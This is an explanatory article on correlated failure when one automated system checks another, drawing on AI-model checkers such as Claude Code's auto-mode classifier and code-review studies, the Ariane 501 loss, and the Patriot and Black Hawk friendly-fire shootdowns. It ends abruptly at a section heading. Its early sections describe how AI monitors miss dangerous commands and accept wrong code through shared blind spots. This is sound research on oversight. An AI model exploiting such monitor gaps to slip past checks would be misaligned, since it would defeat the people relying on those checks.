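# When one automated system checks another: what friendly-fire records, software experiments and AI monitoring show about correlated failure

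## What does a second system add when it checks a first?

Engineers have long used one system to catch the errors of another. Power stations have duplicate pumps, and software firms have a second programmer read a change before release. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do something similar with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, run commands on a computer by themselves. One model does the work, and another model, or a second copy of the same one, checks it.

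Suppose a developer has one model write a program and a second model approve it. The approval is useful evidence that the program is correct if the second model would have objected to the first one's mistakes, but it adds little if both models tend to overlook the same ones.

Such checks are already routine. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions of its programming assistant, on most subscription plans, would have a classifier running on a Claude model approve risky commands instead of asking the user. The blogger henryaj, in *You've got it*, calls this kind of arrangement "tempting fate" because two Claude models have overlapping training and perhaps the same blind spots, whereas a radar that warns of rising ground works nothing like the pilot it protects. The blogger argues by analogy and gives no measurements.

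Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave each of ten current models 2,180 finished pieces of code to accept or reject. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one written by the same model for the same request. Hidden tests from real software projects determined which pieces were correct. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. The reviewers had limited information about each piece, and one with more might do better, but a developer would have learned very little from one of these approvals.

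### Terms

The *checked system* produces the output under review, and the *checker* is meant to catch errors in it. A checker can fail by passing an error, which is a *miss*, or by flagging a correct output, which is a *false alarm*.

Designers can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more misses, or the reverse. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, reports both rates for an early version of its classifier. A fast first stage was instructed to lean towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsidered whatever the first had flagged. The first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 dangerous ones that Claude had attempted in real sessions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, so either rate would be misleading without the other. The strict reviewers in Cuadron and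 Gupta's experiment likewise caught more bad code largely by rejecting more code of every kind.

Two systems fail *independently* if knowing that one has failed on a case does not change the chance that the other fails on it. Their failures are *correlated* if they fail on the same cases more often than they would if they failed independently. A case on which both fail is a *coincident failure*. *False agreement* occurs when both accept the same false claim, so nothing gets flagged.

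A *common cause* is one fault, missing input or wrong assumption that disables several checks at once. The term comes from reliability engineering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also requires a coupling mechanism, meaning whatever connects the components to that cause. Correlated failures do not prove a common cause, since an unusually hard case can defeat two systems with quite different faults.

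### The arithmetic of joint failure

Let the first system fail on a share p₁ of cases and the second on a share p₂. If they fail independently, both fail on p₁ × p₂ of the cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write out the general version:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ (rho) is the *error correlation*, which measures how much the two systems' errors fall on the same cases. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and at most 1. The formula follows from scoring each system 1 on a case it gets wrong and 0 on a case it gets right. The product of the two scores is 1 only where both fail, so its average is the joint failure rate. Subtracting p₁p₂ from that rate gives the covariance of the scores. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, which for a score of 0 or 1 are the square roots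 above, gives ρ, and rearranging that equation gives the formula.

The joint failure rate cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because two systems cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. It can fall below p₁p₂ if ρ is negative, meaning the second system is less likely to fail on cases where the first fails than on other cases.

Gorbett and colleagues use failure rates of 10% and 5% to show that the joint failure rate can vary tenfold while neither system's accuracy changes. The table adds an intermediate joint rate and the share of the checked system's errors that the checker would miss.

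| Error correlation ρ | Both systems fail | Errors missed if the 5% system does the work and the 10% system checks | Errors missed if the 10% system does the work and the 5% system checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 49% | about 25% |
| about 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 100% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the 10% system fails on every case where the 5% system fails, so it would catch none of the 5% system's errors. If the 5% system checked the 10% system instead, it would catch half of the errors, but the developer would do just as well to use the 5% system without a check. The maximum correlation here is 0.69 rather than 1 because two systems with different error rates cannot fail on exactly the same cases.

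Even a modest ρ makes the second system a much weaker check, and this remains true as both systems improve. If both have the same failure rate p, the share of the first system's errors that the second also makes is p + ρ(1 − p), which is never less than ρ. With ρ at 0.3 and p at 10%, that share is 37%. If p falls to 1% and ρ stays the same, the first system makes a tenth as many errors, but the second still misses 31% of them, while an independent checker would miss 1%.

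The formula fits best when two systems judge the same yes-or-no claims, as the models did in Gorbett and colleagues' study. If both systems are wrong about such a claim, they must have given the same verdict. When an answer can be wrong in many ways, two systems that are both wrong will often give different answers, which reveals that there is an error. However, Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

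### Why overall accuracy is the wrong figure

A developer needs to know the checker's miss rate on the cases that the first system gets wrong. The checker's overall accuracy doesn't measure this, because it averages over all cases, and in most of them the first system is right and there is no error to catch.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, show that a judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss most errors. Fourteen models, released between 2023 and 2025, judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of these judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, while one that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught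 the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected more valid feedback than any other judge. Its overall accuracy would be about 82%, so ranking by accuracy would place it below a judge that approved everything.

A second system's miss rate has to be measured on the errors of the particular system it checks, not on errors in general. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 known bugs from public software projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code went in and missed the other half, which surfaced later. The best AI reviewer found 71.9% of the bugs overall, 79.6% of those that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. For a team that adds the AI reviewer as a backstop for its human reviewers, the relevant figure is 64.2%. Together, people and AI found 82.1% of the bugs. They would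 have found roughly 86% if their misses were independent, so the correlation between their misses (ρ) is about 0.17. The true overlap may well be larger, because the test could not include bugs that nobody ever found.

Anthropic's announcement of auto mode contains a similar comparison, though the company used it to make a different point. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one plainly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Of the 116 commands the classifier let through, the testers stopped only 6, or about 5%. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. Adding a tester behind the classifier would therefore have been much less useful than the 13.6% suggests. The testers were working in a mock environment, where a careless approval had no consequences for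 them, so the low rates may not carry over to people guarding their own systems.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a model and its checker together by verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its checker wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers. If the checker misses half of the errors, about 94.5% of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. If it misses only 5% of the errors, the gain is 9.4 points.

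Lu and colleagues tested 37 models that anyone can download and found the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers. They suspect that many recent models already recheck their work while producing it, which leaves little for a second pass to add. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) gives the same explanation for why, in its own trial, a Claude model gained little from reviewing its own code. If this explanation is right, the errors left for the second pass are mainly ones the model cannot detect.

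### Identical copies: the loss of Ariane 501

The extreme case is a backup that is an exact copy of the first system. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. A unit called an inertial reference system calculated the rocket's orientation and movement from gyroscopes and accelerometers. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch to it if the first failed.

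Both units were still running a routine that aligned them before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number small. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded that limit. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup did so first, 36.7 seconds into the flight sequence, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later, "for the same reason". With no working unit to switch to, the main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection.

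The backup's job was to take over from the active unit, not to check it, but the same arithmetic applies. The backup would have helped against a random hardware fault, such as a broken gyroscope, because such faults strike units separately. It added nothing against a design error in the software both units ran, because ρ was then 1. The Inquiry Board blamed the shutdown rule on the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures, and noted that both units were physically healthy when they switched off.

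The common cause included the specification and testing as well as the code. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and the full-flight simulations used software stand-ins for the units. A backup programmed by another firm from the same specification might also have failed, or its programmers might have happened to protect that one conversion. The inquiry could not determine which would have happened. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists repairs that include ending the processor shutdown and reviewing how the rocket handles double failures, but not giving the backup different software.

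Copies of a language model come close to the same limit. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested panels made up of copies of a single model. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for one group of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another.

### Where the evidence comes from

Few engineers would now expect two copies of one program to fail separately, but it is much less clear whether two systems will do so if different teams built them or they work from different information. Military records, software experiments and measurements on AI models all test this, and each has strengths the others lack. Friendly-fire cases, such as the Patriot missile batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, show how layered checks perform under real pressure. However, there are few such cases, and investigators write them up only after the checks have failed,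 so they give no failure rate. Experiments with separately written programs, beginning with a test of independence in 1986, do give rates, because the experimenters could run every program on the same inputs and count the coincident failures. But those programs were much smaller than an air-defence system. Researchers can test language models on many thousands of questions with known answers, and so estimate ρ directly for the systems that developers now set to check one another. These results may not carry over to a dangerous command in the middle of a long working session, which is very different from a test question.

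## How did Patriot batteries shoot down two allied aircraft in 2003?

Patriot is an American air-defence system. The US Army has used it since the early 1980s, at first against aircraft and since 1991 mainly against ballistic missiles. Each battery has a radar, a control truck and several missile launchers. For the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot units. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, these units were assigned to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

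Within two weeks, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the operators' screens showed an enemy missile when there was none. Several other checks should have exposed the mistake before anyone fired, and the reasons they didn't are fairly clear from the records.

### How Patriot crews tell friend from foe

The radar follows each object in the sky, and the computer keeps a *track*, a running record of its position and movement. The computer compares the track with stored criteria and displays a symbol that identifies the object as a friend, an enemy, unknown or a type of missile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists the inputs to this identification as location, speed, electronic emissions and the result of an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge.

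In IFF, a ground station sends a radio challenge, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. There are five modes. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, whose code is unencrypted. A battery can recognise a Mode 1 reply only if someone has loaded the right codes. Mode 4 is encrypted, which makes it harder for an enemy to imitate.

A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will not reply either. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. One reason, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, was that transponders in earlier exercises had received so many challenges that they jammed. Having more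 ground stations check the same aircraft could therefore make the check less reliable.

Two soldiers sit side by side in the control truck. A vice president of Raytheon, Patriot's main manufacturer, told the Los Angeles Times that in a busy battle the two have "exactly the same display up" and confirm targets together (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*). The second soldier may notice something the first has misread, but an error in the display itself will reach both.

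A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while one in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017).

Each battery reports to a battalion headquarters, whose control centre the Army calls the Information and Coordination Central. The centre was meant to give crews a wider picture of the sky, including what other radars and batteries had found, but the links between American air-defence systems were poor. The Defense Science Board concluded that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and that in Iraq even its connection to its own battalion was sometimes weak.

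### The Tornado, check by check

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado ZG710 at about 18,000 feet, instantly killing both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, and it had just begun its descent. The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

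The first error was that the Patriot computer classified a Tornado descending towards its base as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for recognising these missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types in use around the world. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria make a crew less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile, but they also cause more false alarms.

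The physicist Theodore Postol, a long-standing critic of Patriot, still found the mistake hard to understand. He pointed out in The Register's *Patriot missile* that the only anti-radiation missile in the region flew at about twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado must have been subsonic. The Ministry's summary gives no speed criterion, so his objection remains unanswered.

The battery then challenged the aircraft in Mode 4 and got no reply. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly challenged departing aircraft logged no fault, although it had not reported the aircraft at all. The Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any challenge during the mission. It concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The Board also found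 evidence that the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, and concluded that he had not turned the IFF off, although some news reports said that the airmen had failed to turn it on.

Postol also objected that, without recorded data from the battery, nobody could be sure the crew had challenged the Tornado properly. But the Board established that the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working throughout the engagement, and no reply from the aircraft had been confirmed earlier in the mission. Both facts make a fault on the aircraft the more likely explanation.

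Mode 1 should have given the battery another way to recognise the aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew identify the Tornado as friendly.

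That left the crew's judgement, and the Board estimated that they had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, but in a passage about the time limits for ballistic missiles. The Board's figure is probably better, because the Board investigated this engagement in detail and the computer had not classed the Tornado as a ballistic missile. If so, the crew had time to wait, and the Board believed the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. The crew followed the rules of engagement when they fired.

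### One fault, several failed checks

The crew had two signs of danger, but both depended on the same missing IFF reply. The aircraft had not answered the IFF challenge, and the computer had used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for labelling the track as a missile. The Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

As an invented example, suppose that one friendly aircraft in 100 has a dead transponder and that, independently, one in 1,000 flies a path that fits the missile criteria. If the computer requires both before it labels an aircraft as a missile, it will mislabel one friendly aircraft in 100,000. Every mislabelled aircraft will then also fail to reply to an operator's IFF challenge, so the challenge rules out none of them and the chance of error stays at one in 100,000. An operator who assumes that only one mislabelled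 aircraft in 100 would fail to reply may wrongly conclude that the chance has fallen to one in 10 million.

The power failure also kept the crew from using the RAF's procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, because they had no cockpit warning of the failure. It was a common cause in the reliability engineer's sense, since the same fault removed the IFF reply, helped to produce the false label and disabled this further safeguard.

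The missing communications equipment may also have contributed. Without it, the battery lacked much of the wider air picture, and the Board believed that its absence might also have made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain. McCarthy's 2013 Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, states the link more firmly than the Board did. McCarthy concludes that the battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed.

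It is less certain that the Mode 1 codes would have saved the aircraft. The Board held that their absence made the accident more likely. But if the power failure shut down the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have answered in Mode 1 either, and it is unclear from the summary whether this happened. Information from headquarters would more likely have been an independent check, because someone who knew that two Tornados were due back at Ali Al Salem, or who had followed them on another radar, could have recognised the second one even if its transponder was not working.

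### The F/A-18 and the false tracks

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* describes how they kept the batteries in automatic mode but had the launchers put on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April 2003, two F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi ballistic missile and notified the battalion's control centre, which also classified the aircraft as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards it. Two Patriot missiles were launched, and Lieutenant Nathan White, one of the pilots, was killed.

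This sequence comes from a summary of US Central Command's investigation, which the command released 20 months later. According to the summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made operators at all three posts "increasingly confident" that they were detecting the same hostile missile. The matching reports didn't justify that confidence, because the posts were likely to make the same mistakes. Both batteries used Patriot radars and software, and the control centre already had the first battery's report when it designated the track.

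Accounts differ on how the missiles were launched. According to the Washington Post, the control centre ordered the launch. Hawley writes that the officer in charge there ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. Riggs (2004), a Dallas television reporter who lived with the battalion before and during the invasion, reports much the same sequence in *Blue On Blue*, citing unnamed Army sources. If Hawley and Riggs are right, the extra check failed because the officer did not know or had forgotten what the order would do.

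Hawley also disagrees with Central Command about what produced the track on the operators' screens. The official summary states that operators mistook an aircraft for a missile but does not explain how. Riggs's sources likewise said that the screens showed White's F/A-18 as a missile. Hawley argues that electromagnetic interference between radars created a track where there was no object. In this account, the Patriot missile flew to the false target's predicted position and switched on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18 instead.

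There is good evidence that false tracks were widespread. Riggs and his crew saw them repeatedly on screens in Kuwait before the invasion, and watched an officer write daily reports about them. Riggs also quotes an internal Army document that the Army put online by mistake. It recorded that a battery in Jordan had the same problem before the war and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the US Marines in Kuwait. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* quotes another Army report of "spurious" ballistic missiles at various Patriot sites across the region.

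The cause is much less certain. Hawley gives no measurements to support the interference explanation. John Pike, a defence analyst whom Riggs interviewed, suggested that each radar was reporting its own track and that the computers could not reconcile them. Either mechanism could have made nearby batteries produce false tracks together, and a second battery's report would then have been poor confirmation of the first. But according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not replay what the screens had shown. The Defense Science Board also found that the friendly-fire incidents often left too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

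Riggs is also the source of a well-known story in which a Raytheon technician stopped a crew from firing. Before the invasion, he was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait, watching soldiers concentrate on what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, when the technician threw open the door and shouted "Don't shoot!" Soldiers then told the television crew that they had come close to shooting down a Navy F/A-18. Riggs told the story again to CBS News, so the two broadcasts don't independently confirm it. He witnessed the shout himself, and a photographer and a producer were with him on the assignment. But neither broadcast explains how the technician knew that the track was false, or shows that anyone was about to fire. The scare was probably real, but it is unknown whether the technician prevented a shootdown.

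Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 pilot found that a radar near Najaf was targeting his aircraft. He fired a missile at the radar and disabled it, unaware that it belonged to a Patriot battery.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The operators' task would also have been difficult even without any particular fault, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) in the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

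Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. But there were 41,000 sorties, so only one in 20,500 ended in a shootdown. A computer that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 20,000 would still cause two shootdowns in a month if nobody corrected it.

The table extends the calculation to higher rates of false labelling. It assumes that the computer also labels all nine real missiles correctly.

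| Rate of false missile labels | Friendly sorties labelled as missiles | Share of missile labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,500 sorties | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 4,100 sorties | 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 sorties | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 sorties | 410 | 2% |

In the third row, the computer correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly flights, but more than four out of five of its missile labels are wrong. A crew trained to trust the system would not expect this, because in a drill most of the missiles on the screen represent real ones.

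In the same row, a crew that independently caught 95% of the false labels would leave about two friendly aircraft in danger instead of 41. If the crew relied on the same evidence as the computer, all 41 could remain in danger.

Nobody knows the real error rate. Riggs refers to hundreds of false missile tracks, but many of these matched no aircraft, and CBS News reports that the computers usually corrected such errors themselves. Counting sorties also understates the opportunities for error, since several batteries might observe one flight many times. The Defense Science Board thought there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft, enough for even a very rare failure to cause a shootdown.

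No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so almost any aircraft in the sky had to be American or British, as Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, told the Los Angeles Times. Crews had this information available, and it would have protected the Tornado and the F/A-18 if the operators had known that they were dealing with aircraft. But the screen showed a missile in each case, so the information no longer seemed to apply.

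### Why the operators were not an independent check

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked the laboratory to explain how the shootdowns happened. Hawley's team read the inquiry records, interviewed specialists and observed crews in training.

Hawley's central finding was that the operators showed *automation bias*, an unwarranted reliance on an automated system. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms. People may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they may follow its wrong instruction, as the Patriot crews did. In the worst cases, people trust the system even when other evidence contradicts it.

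Hawley mostly blamed decisions that others had made years earlier. As engineers automated more of Patriot's work, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising a computer that controlled it. The developers gave little thought to which tasks would remain for people, or whether people could do them. Several operational tests showed that the computer misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the test results were never incorporated into training or tactics. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the known errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

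CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high" friendly-fire levels in Patriot tests, and the military confirmed that the problem recurred in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one of these exercises, a battery with simulated missiles would have shot down all four F-16s in a formation. A crew who knew this would have had a reason to question a missile symbol, but the crews in Iraq had absorbed a culture of trusting the system "without question".

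Training did little to help. After the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot appeared to have done well, the Army staffed it with less experienced crews and trained them less. The Army's inquiry criticised that training for its "rote drills". Such drills teach operators to carry out the correct steps after a symbol appears, but not to ask whether the symbol is right, as an independent check requires. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is in. The two shootdowns fit this description. A Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, while by Hawley's account the one that hit the F/A-18 was launched automatically.

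Hawley was not a neutral observer, because he had warned against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns vindicated him. But the warning came 11 years earlier, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The lack of a comparison group in his study is a more serious limitation. The study describes crews who failed and the training they had received, so it cannot establish how often other crews with the same training overruled the computer.

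Riggs does report two such cases, though again from unnamed sources. On the night White died, the computers also relabelled the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, had orders to launch, but its officers had more time to examine the flight data and held their fire. The next day, the screen at Echo Battery, which had fired on White, showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the control centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

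If these reports are accurate, the operators could catch a wrong label when they had time to look at other data or a recent reason to doubt the label. An operator could press a tab on the screen to see a track's speed, which would have helped to distinguish an aircraft from a ballistic missile. On the night of the shootdown, Echo Battery launched its missiles before anyone there had checked the speed.

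### The case for automation

Ballistic missiles leave very little time for human judgement. Some of Iraq's flew at up to three times the speed of sound, and commanders feared that they might carry chemical weapons. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Data from other sensors confirmed eight successes, and the Board judged the ninth probable. None of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, the units did not fire at another six missiles because of where they were expected to land.

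Critics at first doubted the figure, with some reason. The Army had claimed 45 interceptions in the 1991 war and later cut the number to 24, while a congressional investigator told the Los Angeles Times that the best evidence supported four at most. The 2003 figure is more reliable because it does not depend on Patriot's own records alone. However, the Board noted that the Iraqi missiles fired in 2003 were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

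The nine interceptions show that Patriot rarely missed a real missile. They don't show how often it raised false alarms, because a battery that fired at everything would have the same perfect record. But any remedy that slowed the crews down would risk letting some missiles through.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, because there is often no time to ask, and writes that it effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed stopping, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

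People also misidentify targets when they control the trigger themselves. A review of recent American operations by CNA (2018), a US research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, often by soldiers who could see their targets. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation when many missiles arrive at once, because operators would be overwhelmed and might do harm by distrusting the computer.

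He objected to using the same arrangement everywhere. Patriot's automatic mode descended from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly objects to hit by mistake. Patriot worked lower down, in crowded airspace. The Defense Science Board similarly found that an operating style designed for heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to a month with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and faced a single track, so a brief delay would have been much less dangerous than in a mass attack.

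### The remedies

The Defense Science Board wanted the military to repair Mode 4 and set up safe return corridors, which are agreed routes for friendly aircraft coming home. Batteries can identify an aircraft in a corridor by where it is and how it flies, even if its transponder fails, but planners must share the route with every battery. ZG710 had followed the published speed and height procedures for its return, but whoever wrote them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

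The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the Tornado inquiry, recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off. The ground test before engine start could not detect a fault that developed later, and the unit that routinely challenged departing aircraft had not positively confirmed that ZG710 was replying. Under the new check, a missing reply would count as a fault to investigate. Because this check would miss equipment that failed later in the flight, he also recommended modifying the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The crew could then follow the procedure for flying without IFF.

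The Defense Science Board recommended giving the batteries' operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it. These changes matter because an operator with more authority but the same display and habits would probably keep agreeing with the computer. The Army changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach operators how to question a classification. It also added oversight of decisions to fire.

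Progress was slow despite these changes. When the Army tested upgraded Patriot software a few years after the war, Hawley's team found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still far too frequent. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training had not become substantially longer and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced a situation they had not practised.

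## What do other friendly-fire records add, and what can they not show?

In both Patriot shootdowns, the operators trusted a missile symbol on a screen. Two other well-documented cases began differently. In 1994, American fighter pilots misidentified two American helicopters by eye, although the crew of a nearby radar aircraft knew the helicopters were in the area. In 2024, the crew of an American warship fired at two jets from their own carrier, unaware that their identification equipment was faulty.

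### The Black Hawks, check by check

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. A coalition had closed the area to Iraqi aircraft to protect Kurdish refugees. The helicopters were carrying coalition officers and Kurdish representatives. An Air Force accident board investigated within weeks. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's investigative office, later corrected the board on several points.

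The flight schedule should have prevented the encounter, because each day fighters had to search the no-fly zone for Iraqi aircraft before any other coalition aircraft entered. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that commanders had exempted the Black Hawks from this rule because the helicopters flew so often to the border town of Zakhu, but had not told the fighter pilots. The daily flight order listed "as required" in place of the helicopters' flying times. The F-15 pilots therefore entered the zone believing there were no friendly helicopters in it, as almost everyone involved had told them.

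The lead pilot picked up a low, slow contact on his radar and challenged it by IFF in Mode 1, but saw no reply. The helicopters were using the Mode 1 code meant for flights outside the zone, as other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely did. The president of the accident board blamed this code for the missing reply. But an Air Force task force later found that, on two of the challenges the pilot described, his equipment should have displayed any Mode 1 reply, whatever the code.

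He also tried Mode 4, the encrypted mode. A friendly reply appeared for about a second, then vanished for the remaining four or five seconds of the challenge. On the day of the shootdown he reported a positive Mode 4 reply, but nine days later he testified that it had been an anomaly in the system. Nobody has explained why the reply was so brief, and tests on the lead F-15's equipment found no fault that would account for it.

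At the same time, an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) was receiving IFF replies from the helicopters. This large radar aircraft was flying over Turkey, and its crew controlled coalition flights and identified unknown aircraft. The crew knew that the Black Hawks had left Zakhu and were heading further into the zone. The helicopters' radar and IFF signals had faded as they entered mountains, but the IFF replies began to return about seven minutes before the shootdown and then continued without a break for two minutes. The F-15s and the helicopters did not get too close together on the screen for the crew to tell them apart until the last two minutes.

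The F-15 pilots reported the unknown contact to the AWACS twice. According to Leveson and colleagues, the AWACS crew first replied that they had no radar contact at that position. After the second report, a controller said he had radar returns there but did not mention that they might be friendly. The AWACS crew came closest to being an independent check, because they had their own receiver and had spoken to the helicopter pilots, but they did not pass on the information the F-15 pilots needed. The helicopter crews could not correct the mistake either, because they were on a different radio frequency.

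One officer aboard the AWACS had the authority to stop an attack. The rules required the F-15 pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to him, but they did not. Although he knew about the interception, he did not intervene, because he did not think the pilots had committed to an attack and he was considering whether the contact might be an Iraqi trap. The accident board thought the pilots had reason to believe he was listening. If so, they may have taken his silence as approval while he was waiting for them to say what they intended.

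### A confirmation without an identification

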